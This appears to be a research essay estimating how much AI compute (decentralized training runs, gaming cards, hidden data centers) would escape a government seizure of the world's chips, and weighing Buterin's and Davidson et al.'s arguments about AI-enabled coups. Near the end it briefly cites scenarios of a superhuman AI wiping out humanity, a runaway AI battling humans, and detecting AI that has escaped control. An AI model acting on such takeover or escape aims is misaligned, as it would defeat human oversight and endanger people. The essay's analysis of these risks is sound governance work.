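A 1,000-fold gap that shrinks by a factor of four each year closes in 5.0 years (4^t = 1,000). Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000. Its data are compatible with either starting gap, because the decentralized runs ranged from 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest run at the time, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. Decentralized runs would catch up at the end of 2030 or in mid-2031, depending on the starting gap.

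The trend may be slower than 20-fold a year. Epoch AI derives the 20-fold figure from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. If that increase took five years, the average was 14-fold a year, and catching up would take between six and seven years. Covenant-72B doesn't support the faster rate either, because its 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP are within the range Epoch AI had already recorded in December 2025. To stay on the 20-fold trend, the record run in October 2026 would have to be about 15 times larger than Covenant-72B.

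Epoch AI doubts that decentralized projects can gather enough compute to keep up this growth. It expects that their runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that rapid growth could last another three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes only 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase 2.8 years. Three to six years would be about right if the runs grew fourfold a year, which is the rate at which the gap is shrinking, so Epoch AI may have used the wrong rate. If so, its case against their catching up is stronger than it claims. By the time decentralized runs had grown 5,000-fold, the leading runs would have grown almost 100-fold and would still be about 20 times larger. With no more machines to recruit, the decentralized projects would then fall further behind.

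Existing networks may also be slower than Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the network that trained Covenant-72B had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 1/300 the speed of a leading data center. But the batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is less than 1/4,000 the speed of a leading data center.

The gap is wider for consumer cards. Pluralis-8B used about 16,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Even if such runs also grew 20-fold a year, they would need seven years to catch up with a frontier that kept growing 5-fold a year. A consolidator that stopped the sale of new cards would make that much growth very unlikely.

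### Folding@home and Bitcoin

The lower end of Epoch AI's range comes from Folding@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, for medical research. Its speed peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as was used to train GPT-4.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns against translating Folding@home's raw FLOP into AI training, which is a very different kind of work. At its peak, Folding@home used about 280,000 GPUs, which supplied around 94% of its speed. Today's gaming cards are faster at AI work than those were. If 280,000 people each contributed a card with 6% of an H100's speed, and the network used the cards as efficiently as Pluralis-8B did, they would supply 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. This is close to Epoch AI's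 figure, but the cards would have to run day and night, and the software would have to work with small memories and slow uploads.

Folding@home is the more relevant comparison for a world after a seizure, because its volunteers used machines they already had. It peaked early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people wanted to help. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long 2024) notes that its normal capacity was much lower. A seizure might motivate people just as strongly, but Folding@home was legal, and the police had no reason to look for its volunteers.

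Bitcoin provides the upper end of the range. Epoch AI values the network's machines and infrastructure at about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data center of about 1 gigawatt that could do a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Bitcoin machines cannot train models, so this comparison assumes that participants could buy $30 billion worth of AI chips instead. A consolidator that controlled the chip factories could prevent that, leaving people outside its control with only the cards they had hidden or kept. The Bitcoin figure therefore far overestimates what could be gathered after a successful seizure.

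### Company hopes and the governance analysis

Long, who works at Pluralis, argued in 2024 that no fundamental technical obstacle prevented decentralized training. Pluralis-8B has since shown that two obstacles, slow connections and small memories, can be overcome for a model of that size. Long also argued that decentralized networks could gather far more computing power than any company and might therefore produce the best models. He noted that Bitcoin mining used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 240 megawatts. But Bitcoin miners earn money they can spend immediately, and contributors to an AI model so far have no comparable income. Companies also have much more computing power now, and Colossus 2 alone has four times the capacity of Meta's planned H100s.

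The Fair Observer opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) claims that every major objection to decentralized training no longer holds. It says that Pluralis used thousands of GPUs, but the company reports 330 contributing nodes over the whole training run and about 60 at a time.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* is more cautious. It warns that models trained without a central coordinator could be hard to shut down, but points out that new training methods change how people can use compute without reducing the amount they need. Large companies can also adopt any successful method and apply it to far more chips, as Google has done with DiLoCo. The startups aimed to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, but that December, Epoch AI found that their largest pretraining runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the leading ones.

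Other experts doubt that home computers will matter at the frontier. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, considered frontier training on a network of ordinary computers almost impossible, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. He thought a network of small data centers was more realistic, and was unsure how much reinforcement learning would change this. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate compute, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for frontier training, even if they spread it over several sites. A government could therefore still monitor those companies.

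After a seizure, a consolidator could also disrupt current training networks by seizing the servers they rely on or ordering internet providers to block their traffic. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through storage run by the American company Cloudflare, and Pluralis used its own servers to control who could join. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* notes that no training network is fully decentralized yet, although some startups want to build one. Such a network would have no central server to seize, but its members would still have to find one another and exchange data for months without attracting attention.

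## How much work could the remaining machines do with existing models?

Five million surviving gaming cards could generate about 230 million tokens per second if they ran small open-weight models around the clock. That is about a fifth of the rate at which Google processed tokens in May 2026, although Google's total also includes input tokens. In 2025, the best models that could run on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The surviving machines would be good at work that splits into many small jobs, but poor at tasks that need one very large model or a long chain of steps.

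### Which model fits and how fast it runs

A model runs at full speed only if it fits in the graphics card's own memory. Epoch AI uses this formula to work out the largest model for a card:

Memory needed = weights + cache + overhead

People who run models at home usually compress the weights to about 4 bits each, and Epoch AI assumes an average of 0.54 bytes per parameter. Memory must also hold a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which saves the model from reprocessing all of it for every new token. Epoch AI allows 7.1 GB of cache for about 8,000 tokens of text, plus 2.1 GB for software overhead. With these allowances, an RTX 4090 with 24 GB can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 with 32 GB can hold one with about 40 billion.

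Longer texts need a larger cache, which leaves less memory for the model. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length the cache takes up about 16 GB, and the largest model that fits has 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 11 billion on the RTX 4090. Many newer models have much smaller caches, so the examples below assume 1 GB per 8,000 tokens for a model with 30 billion parameters.

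Memory size decides which model fits, while memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from its memory each second, decides how fast the model answers one user. The chip has to read the weights again for every token it writes, which sets an upper limit:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB. An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes per second from its memory. If it has to read every parameter for each token, it can generate at most 1,800 ÷ 15 = 120 tokens per second. That is around 90 English words per second, far faster than anyone can read. The real speed is lower, partly because the chip also has to read the key-value cache.

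### Mixture-of-experts models, laptops and phones

A mixture-of-experts model needs to read only a small part of its weights for each token, so it runs faster than a model of the same size that reads all of them. Much of its network consists of "experts", and a small built-in router picks a few of them for each token. All the experts still have to be in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

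Alibaba released two Qwen3 models of nearly the same size in April 2025. One reads all of its 33 billion parameters for every token, and the other reads only about 3 billion of its 31 billion. In Epoch AI's data, the first scored 66.8% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and the second scored 62%. The owner of a gaming card who chose the second model could get up to ten times the speed and lose a few percentage points of accuracy.

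The table applies the bandwidth rule to several machines, with all weights at 4 bits. The bandwidths are the manufacturers' figures, except the phone's 60 GB per second, which is a rough estimate.

| Machine | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Parameters | Weights in memory | Read per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 1,800 | 30 billion | 15 GB | 15 GB | 120 |
| RTX 5090 | 1,800 | 30 billion, 3 billion per token | 15 GB | 1.5 GB | 1,200 |
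| RTX 4060 | 272 | 8 billion | 4 GB | 4 GB | 68 |
| MacBook Pro with M4 Max, 128 GB | 546 | 117 billion, 5.1 billion per token | 59 GB | 2.6 GB | 210 |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra, 512 GB | 819 | 671 billion, 37 billion per token | 336 GB | 18.5 GB | 44 |
| Recent phone, 8 GB | 60 | 3 billion | 1.5 GB | 1.5 GB | 40 |

An RTX 5090 will not reach 1,200 tokens per second this way, because at such speeds other steps take longer than reading the weights. But the rule explains why the large shared memory of Macs suits mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory but can run well even if that memory is fairly slow. The 671-billion-parameter model in the table is DeepSeek's V3.

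The rule applies only to writing new text. When a model reads a prompt, it can process many tokens for each reading of the weights, so the chip's computing speed sets the limit. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. At its rated speed, the AI circuit in Apple's M4 would therefore need at least two and a half minutes to read a prompt of 100,000 tokens with a 30-billion-parameter model. This makes a Mac tedious to use for work on long documents or large programs.

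A PC can also keep part of a model in its ordinary memory, which is larger but many times slower than the memory on the graphics card. Epoch AI excluded this option because it is slow, and also excluded compression below 4 bits, which lowers quality. It expects that people who accepted either drawback could modestly narrow the gap to the frontier.

### Why data centers get more from each chip

A chip that answers one user spends most of its time waiting for its memory. An H100 running the 30-billion-parameter model for one person does less than 1% of the arithmetic it is capable of. Data centers avoid this waste by batching, which means answering many requests at the same time. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to write the next token of every answer in the batch. Each request needs its own cache, so the total speed is at most:

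Total tokens per second = B × bandwidth ÷ (weights + B × cache)

B is the number of requests in the batch. An H100 can hold this model and 60 requests if each request has a 1 GB cache. With all 60, it can generate up to 2,700 tokens per second in total, compared with about 210 for a single request. An RTX 5090 can hold the model and 15 such requests, and can generate up to 900 tokens per second in total, compared with about 110 for a single request.

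A gaming card therefore benefits from batching too, but its owner rarely has 15 questions at once. With one user, the RTX 5090 produces 1/24 as much as a busy H100, although its memory bandwidth is more than half the H100's. A program that works on many documents in parallel could fill the batch, and so could a network that sends the card other people's requests. Even 900 tokens per second is only a few kilobytes of text per second, which a home connection can easily carry.

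Data centers can also produce a single answer faster. They split a model's weights across several chips, which read their parts at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. The chips have to exchange results many times per token, which works over the links inside a server but not between homes. Google's chief executive says in his speech *I/O 2026* that an optimized version of Gemini 3.5 Flash generates tokens 12 times as fast as other frontier models (Pichai, 2026).

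### How far behind the frontier a single card is

In 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models small enough to run on one top gaming card with the best models of any kind. The size limit was 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was the best card, and 40 billion after the RTX 5090 came out. Epoch fitted a straight line to each group's scores over time and measured the average gap between the lines in months.

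| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the next two | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' choices between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% in December 2024. The first three results in the table are not fully independent, because the index includes the other two tests. LM Arena is the only measure based on people's own questions, and it showed the longest lag. But small models were also improving faster than frontier models on LM Arena, by 125 points a year compared with 80.

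Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In at least one suspicious case in its data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, 12 points more than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, 22 points less. Tuning could explain this, but so could the model's size, since 4 billion parameters can't store many facts and factual knowledge matters more on MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI also took its scores from benchmark databases and developers instead of testing 4-bit copies on a gaming card, so its estimate of the lag probably leaves out any loss of performance from compression.

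Most owners have a much weaker card than the RTX 5090. An 8 GB card can hold a compressed model with 8 billion parameters if the text is short. DeepSeek published a model of that size in May 2025 that scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released seven months earlier. The DeepSeek model has no LM Arena score in Epoch AI's data, so it is unclear whether users would have liked its answers as much as Claude's.

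### Measurements from 2026

The best open-weight models overall are closer to the frontier than the best that fit on one card. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best overall were an average of four months behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The average gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

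Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag uses a lenient rule, under which an open model has caught up if the older leading model is not significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months. The true gap may also be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

The 2026 data allow a rough comparison, on one scale, between a model that fits on a single card and the best open-weight model. The earlier figures of four months and, for a single card, 6 to 12 months can't be subtracted from each other, because the two studies used different methods and covered different periods. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, a card-sized model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on the index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten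 months behind. The best open-weight model in February 2026, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148.2. The frontier had passed that score by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out with a score of 150, so Kimi K2.5 was between six and seven months behind in late February.

This suggests that the limit of a single card added about four months. But the estimate compares only two models, and the confidence interval for Qwen 3.5 Flash, 141 to 151, includes GPT-5's score. The Qwen score also comes from the version Alibaba hosts in its own data centers, and a compressed copy on a gaming card might do slightly worse.

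All these lags depend on developers continuing to publish new weights. After a seizure, people would have only the models they had already downloaded and any they could still train themselves.

### Long agentic tasks

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested models on four benchmarks of long agentic tasks. The benchmarks cover software engineering, deep research and office work, and most are new enough to limit memorization. Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, overtook OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months. These lags are consistent with the four to six months on the broader index.

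In early 2025, open models took 8.5 months to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model. Cloutier and colleagues conclude, from only three generations of models, that the time to catch up halves with each generation. They doubt that benchmarks fully capture real work. Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software around it.

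These results are weak evidence of what a gaming card can do, because the open models that caught up are far too large to fit on one. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters, so its compressed weights alone would fill 17 RTX 5090s. A small model is probably further behind on agentic tasks than on short questions, because an early mistake can ruin all the later steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. At 97% per step, it does so only 5% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the difference.

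Memory is another obstacle. An agent may have to keep 100,000 tokens of instructions, files and earlier steps in its cache. With the efficient cache assumed above, these take about 12 GB and just fit beside a 30-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090. They would take almost 90 GB with the larger cache in Epoch AI's formula.

### What five million cards could produce

If owners kept 60 to 150 million cards, as estimated earlier, five million would be 3% to 8% of them. Suppose these are better cards with 16 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 600 GB per second, each running a model with 14 billion parameters. The weights take 7 GB and the cache takes 0.7 GB per request. If a card reaches 60% of the theoretical speed, it generates about 47 tokens per second for one request, or 257 in total for ten simultaneous requests. The bandwidth and the 60% are assumptions, and output is proportional to each.

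In May 2026, Pichai said Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, the latest total for a large provider. TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026) converts this to roughly 1.2 billion tokens per second. The percentages in the table are shares of Google's total.

| Use of the five million cards | On 10% of the time | On 50% of the time | Always on |
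|---|---|---|---|
| One request at a time | 23 million per second (2%) | 117 million (10%) | 234 million (19%) |
| Ten requests at a time | 129 million (11%) | 643 million (53%) | 1.3 billion (106%) |

Pichai says that top companies process about 1 trillion tokens a day, or 12 million per second. Even at the lowest figure, the cards would write as many tokens as two such companies process. To reach the highest figure, owners would have to leave their PCs on day and night, and somebody would have to keep ten requests waiting for every card. For people who use their own machine, the most realistic case is in the top row, somewhere between 10% and 50%.

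Google's total has probably grown since. In May its models processed about 19 billion tokens per minute for outside developers, and TechRadar reports nearly 32 billion per minute for the third quarter. If Google's other uses grew as fast, its total would be about 2 billion tokens per second, and all the shares in the table would fall by two fifths.

The comparison is also uneven because Google counts tokens "processed", which presumably includes both the prompts its models read and the answers they write, while the table counts only tokens written. If nine tenths of Google's tokens were input, its models would be writing 120 million per second, about as many as the cards would write in the 50% case with one request at a time. A gaming card can read thousands of tokens per second, so with the same mix of reading and writing, each card would process about 410 tokens per second instead of 47,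 and five million of them would easily exceed Google's total.

If each surviving card has 15% of an H100's computing speed, five million cards equal 750,000 H100s, compared with Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. By that measure, the cards could do about 15% of the work of Google's hardware, and less if they were often switched off. Comparing token counts would overstate the cards' capacity because Google probably runs much larger models for many of its services, and larger models need more computation per token.

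Token counts are also a poor measure of usefulness. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that an earlier total from Google mostly reflected computing effort, not practical value. Reasoning models, for example, can write thousands of tokens that no user reads. TechRadar cites a SanDisk estimate of 5 billion tokens generated per second worldwide in 2026. Five million cards that were always on would add 5% to 26% to that. But SanDisk sells storage to data centers and hasn't published the assumptions behind its estimate.

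Hardly anyone offers a home PC for this work today, and the price of tokens helps explain why. *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, by Walker, an employee of the AI model marketplace OpenRouter, reports that the average price there had fallen to $0.14 per million tokens by late September 2026. At that price, a card generating 47 tokens per second would earn about 2 cents an hour. If the PC draws 350 watts and electricity costs 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it costs 5 cents an hour. Handling ten requests at once, it would earn 13 cents an hour. OpenRouter's average probably includes a lot of cheap input tokens, so output tokens may sell for more. Higher prices after a seizure would lead many more owners to offer their PCs.

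### Work that can be divided

Millions of separate cards are most useful for jobs that don't depend on one another. One card can translate a document while another sorts emails or looks for errors in a program. Much of today's use seems to be of this kind. Walker reports that open-weight models handle about 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter but account for only 26% of the spending. Customers use them for everyday work such as classifying texts, extracting data and carrying out single steps for agents. Most of these models run in data centers and many are too large for a gaming card, so the figures only show that a lot of work doesn't need a frontier model.

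Some difficult problems can also be divided among many cards, if the answers are easy to check. Suppose a small model has a 5% chance of finding a proof that a computer program can verify. If 100 cards try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual chance would be lower. If the model can't solve the problem at all, more cards won't help. They also help little when nobody can tell which of the 100 answers is right, as with business strategy or a medical diagnosis.

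A long chain of reasoning is hard to speed up because each step depends on the one before. An agent that had to generate a million tokens in sequence would need almost six hours at 47 tokens per second, no matter how many other cards were free. A data center that ran ten times as fast would finish in about 35 minutes. The difference is unimportant for a report due next week, but it could decide a contest between an attacker and a defender in computer security.

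Tasks that need a very large model are the hardest for dispersed machines. Seventeen people with an RTX 5090 each could split Kimi K2.6 between their homes, but every token would have to pass through all 17 machines. If each transfer took 20 milliseconds, the network would generate about 3 tokens per second, and an answer of 10,000 tokens would take almost an hour. The network could work on many answers at once, so its total output might be respectable, but each answer would still take that long.

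Putting the 17 cards in one room would remove most of that delay. At the 2025 price of up to $2,500 per card, they would cost up to $42,500, and at full load they would draw around 10 kilowatts. That is a sixth of what an average building in the Johor mining raids drew, so a company or a group of friends could run a near-frontier open model without attracting much attention. A data center could still run thousands of copies of the same model, each at a higher speed.

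## What share could be seized, and would the rest restrain the consolidator?

If every government took part, a seizure could capture or shut down about 91% to 98% of the world's useful AI compute. The United States and China together could reach 74% to 89%, and the United States alone 65% to 79%. Even the smallest remainder, about 2%, could give hundreds of millions of people a competent AI adviser, but it could not match the consolidator's own AI unless the consolidator left most of the seized chips switched off.

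### A formula for what remains

Residual compute = hD + (1 − y)C

D is the compute in data centers, and h is the share of D that stays hidden or out of reach. C is the useful compute in consumer machines, after discounting for limited memory and idle hours, and y is the share of C that owners surrender.

Suppose, in round numbers, that D is 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly what companies had bought by the end of 2025, and C is 1 million. If 5% of the data-center compute escapes seizure and owners surrender 20% of the consumer compute, 1 million H100-equivalents remain free in data centers and 0.8 million in consumer hardware. The consolidator has seized 19.2 million out of 21 million, or 91%.

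The remaining 1.8 million H100-equivalents have almost four times the capacity of Amazon's Indiana campus, one of the largest sites in late 2025, and more than Colossus 2 had in September 2026. But nobody could run them as one cluster, because they would be spread across hidden server rooms and millions of homes, with slow connections between them. For a large training run, the total matters less than the size of the largest group of chips that can work together, which might be a single hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

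### Three consolidators

The estimates below use D = 31 million, the stock in mid-2026. This includes uninstalled chips, since a government can also seize chips in a warehouse. C is 0.7 million, the central estimate for jobs that fit on one gaming card.

h depends partly on where the compute is. About 72% is in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. The case most favorable to the consolidator assumes that the US government can reach half of that 18% through American owners. That half is a guess, because Epoch AI's ownership figures do not show where each company's chips are.

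Owners would also hide chips inside the participating countries. The best available guide to how many is the smuggling of chips into China, estimated at 1.5% to 8% of the world's stock by the end of 2025. If the United States acted alone, h in the least favorable case would be 34%, which is the 28% of chips abroad plus 8% of the 72% at home.

For y, the estimates use the 25% to 70% range from past recalls, but only in participating countries. The assumed share of the world's gaming cards is a fifth for the United States and two fifths for the United States and China together. These shares are also guesses, but they hardly affect the result. Each table cell lists the value more favorable to the consolidator first.

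| Consolidator | h | y | Residual compute (H100-equivalents) | Share seized | Seized compute per unit left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 20% to 34% | 14% to 5% | 6.8 to 11.2 million | 79% to 65% | 3.7 to 1.8 |
| United States and China | 10% to 25% | 28% to 10% | 3.6 to 8.4 million | 89% to 74% | 7.8 to 2.8 |
| All governments | 1.5% to 8% | 70% to 25% | 0.7 to 3.0 million | 98% to 91% | 46 to 10 |

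If the United States acted alone, most of the compute it didn't seize would be in working data centers abroad, under governments that could combine many of the chips for training. China's roughly 3 million H100-equivalents would restrain the US government much more than all the gaming cards in the world. Only a worldwide seizure would leave mainly hidden server rooms and home computers.

The worldwide estimate could be too favorable to the consolidator. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures include 3.36 million chips outside China's share that nobody has traced to a particular company. If a worldwide search found none of them, which is unlikely, h would be 17%.

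### Which input matters most

The next table starts from a middle case for the worldwide effort, with h = 3% and y = 50%, which leaves 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Each row changes only one input from that case.

| Input | Range | Residual compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden share of data-center compute (h) | 1.5% to 8% | 0.8 to 2.8 million |
| Usable consumer compute (C) | 0.2 to 2.3 million | 1.0 to 2.1 million |
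| Share surrendered (y) | 70% to 25% | 1.1 to 1.5 million |
| Data-center compute (D) | 28 to 34 million | 1.2 to 1.4 million |

The range for C is narrower than the earlier one of 76,000 to 6.8 million, which assumed that the number of cards, their speed, their memory and their hours were all low or all high at once. If the four vary independently, their errors partly cancel. The high and low values of these inputs differ by factors of 3, 2.5, 2.4 and 5, which combine as follows:

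Uncertainty factor = exp(½ × √(ln²3 + ln²2.5 + ln²2.4 + ln²5)) ≈ 3.2

Dividing and multiplying the central estimate of 0.7 million by 3.2 gives the range in the table.

The hidden share, h, matters most. One percentage point of h is 310,000 H100-equivalents, and a consolidator would have to collect another 44% of the world's usable consumer compute to make up for it. The consolidator should therefore pursue the last few percent of accelerators before it searches homes.

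This ranking would change if owners responded to a seizure by running their PCs day and night. C would then be about 3.3 million. Even if owners surrendered half of that, 1.6 million would remain, compared with 0.9 million in hidden accelerators. However, an interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI that has escaped human control, says the price of computer memory tripled between 2024 and early 2026. They expect such prices to push advanced AI further toward the cloud and make local AI less practical.

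The hidden accelerators could be in a few large sites or, more likely, in thousands of small rooms. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could technically run 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that the constant repairs a large training run needs would be extremely difficult there. Technicians could reach the machines far more easily in a disused mine, and a state could pass off the construction as mining.

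Running a model, however, takes only a small room. A cybersecurity director quoted in *Signals in the Noise* puts the minimum for a frontier-capable system at 8 to 16 GPUs, or 72 or more for mixture-of-experts models. At 8 to 72 H100s per copy, 930,000 hidden H100s could run 13,000 to 116,000 copies, if their holders had the weights.

### Uses of the remaining compute

An AI model only has to be good enough for some purposes, but for others it has to be better or faster than an opponent's. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain this difference in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. For example, computers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger model gains almost nothing. In zero-sum competition, such as stock trading or a lawsuit,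 even a slightly better model can win most of the reward.

**Information and advice** require only an absolute level of capability. A model that can explain a medicine's side effects or translate a foreign news report remains just as useful after someone builds a better one. Five million remaining gaming cards, each running half the time and answering one request at a time, could provide a billion people with 10,000 tokens each per day, or around 7,500 English words. But the consolidator could cut the internet connections between the cards and their users, and each card would then serve only its owner's household.

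**Cyber defense.** In the short run, the ratio of the consolidator's compute to its opponents' matters a lot. Suppose both sides search the same program for the same flaw with equally good models, and each side's chance of finding it first is proportional to its compute. In the middle case above, the consolidator has 24 times as much compute, so it finds the flaw first 96% of the time. It may not need a flaw if it can order Microsoft or Nvidia to send a harmful update. In the long run, defenders may need only a certain amount of compute, whatever the ratio, because a program without exploitable flaws is safe from an attacker with any amount of compute. They would have to remove those flaws before the attack.

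**Organizing opposition.** People have organized strikes and revolutions without any AI, and a small local model can already help them write leaflets, translate messages and plan logistics. More compute would add little. For surveillance, the consolidator could use a small part of the seized compute to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 8 billion people. That is 80 trillion tokens a day, about three quarters of Google's daily volume in May 2026. Leaving the opposition with more chips would therefore not make it much safer. Encryption and offline meetings would protect it better, because they keep what people say away from the consolidator's models.

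Only some **research** depends on beating the consolidator. Finding a cure or a mathematical proof is useful even after the consolidator has found it, if the consolidator keeps it secret or charges too much for it. In a race to develop a weapon or a defense against one, speed matters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the residual 1.3 million could support a meaningful amount of research. But the three companies could put tens of thousands of chips on one experiment, whereas dispersed researchers could mostly run many small ones.

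**Matching the consolidator's AI** depends on the ratio by definition. What counts is how much of the seized compute the consolidator uses, which can be much less than the amount it took:

Consolidator's advantage = compute it uses ÷ residual compute

If the consolidator used all 30.4 million H100-equivalents, its advantage in the middle case would be 24 to 1. A coalition that seized chips only for denial might run 5% of them, for hospitals and other approved work. That would give it about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, barely more than everyone else combined. The consolidator would therefore gain superior AI by capturing the chips for its own use, but not through denial alone.

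### The case for dispersed AI

Vitalik Buterin makes the most developed argument that weaker, scattered AI can restrain a much stronger one. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticizes a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI wipes out humanity in 2030. He objects that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. He thinks the second-best AI in such a world could fill buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus sensors, which he estimates could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20.

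Buterin's argument about persuasion fits the gaming cards best. People would run a local AI that is loyal to them and warns them of scams and manipulation. A super-persuader would then face a person aided by an only slightly less capable analyzer, rather than a person alone. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example. Buterin adds that such tools might be enough if they reached the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions. Few gaming cards would be needed for that group.

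He also thinks cybersecurity will eventually favor the defender. If everyone has access to AI that finds bugs or proves code correct, developers can remove flaws before they release a program. Some bugs would remain, either in unimportant components or because people's intentions are too complicated to specify, but he thinks critical systems can avoid both problems. He concedes that an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug finder would find many flaws in the short term, and that he is more optimistic than most experts.

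The defense does not have to be perfect. Buterin argues that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position from attacking. The same reasoning applies to a government. If success would bring it a gain G and failure a loss L, an attack is worth the risk only if:

Chance of failure < G ÷ (G + L)

A ruler who has nine times as much to lose as to gain would hold back at a 10% risk of failure. One who values total control as highly as survival would accept a risk of failure of up to 50%. The argument is therefore stronger against a cautious government that is already secure than against a desperate or fanatical one.

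Buterin's hopes depend on three conditions. Local authorities must control physical security, the leading AI must be unable to hack all of their defenses at once, and the AI must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. A consolidator that had just seized the world's data centers would violate the first condition in many countries. It would probably also control the largest online platforms, which could violate the third.

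In his scenario, the defenders have AI nearly as good as the leader's, and he says that defense becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he described a worst case in which someone discovers a way to increase compute a hundredfold, finds all the other improvements before anyone else and takes over everything. A worldwide seizure would produce a 10- to 46-fold advantage without any discovery.

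*d/acc* (Buterin 2025) proposes giving humanity the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for one or two years in an emergency. A worldwide seizure could reach almost exactly that share. Buterin writes that reducing compute 10 to 100 times could easily decide whether a runaway AI wins or loses a fast battle against humans. If he is right, the same reduction could decide a battle between a consolidator and the people whose compute it took.

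His proposal avoids this danger by denying the compute to everyone. New industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all signed a permit every week. The permit would apply to all chips or none, so a government could not keep its own chips running while others' were shut off. Consumer hardware would be exempt. It is a good model for a coalition that wants a pause, but the roughly 31 million H100-equivalents already sold lack the mechanism, so it would not help against a consolidator that seized them.

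### The case that a large lead decides

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the opposing case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can bring down a government by refusing to shoot or work, but advanced AI could replace both. One of the main dangers the three authors identify is exclusive access, where a few leaders control AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. A seizure that captured the leading developers' models along with the chips would create that situation.

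By their argument, a comparison of chips is also incomplete, because people can restrain the consolidator as long as it needs millions of them as soldiers, technicians and officials. Even simple AI can help them communicate and coordinate. Once machines can replace them, refusing to work is a weaker threat. The opposition then needs AI that can compete directly, so the 24-to-1 ratio would matter much more than it does today.

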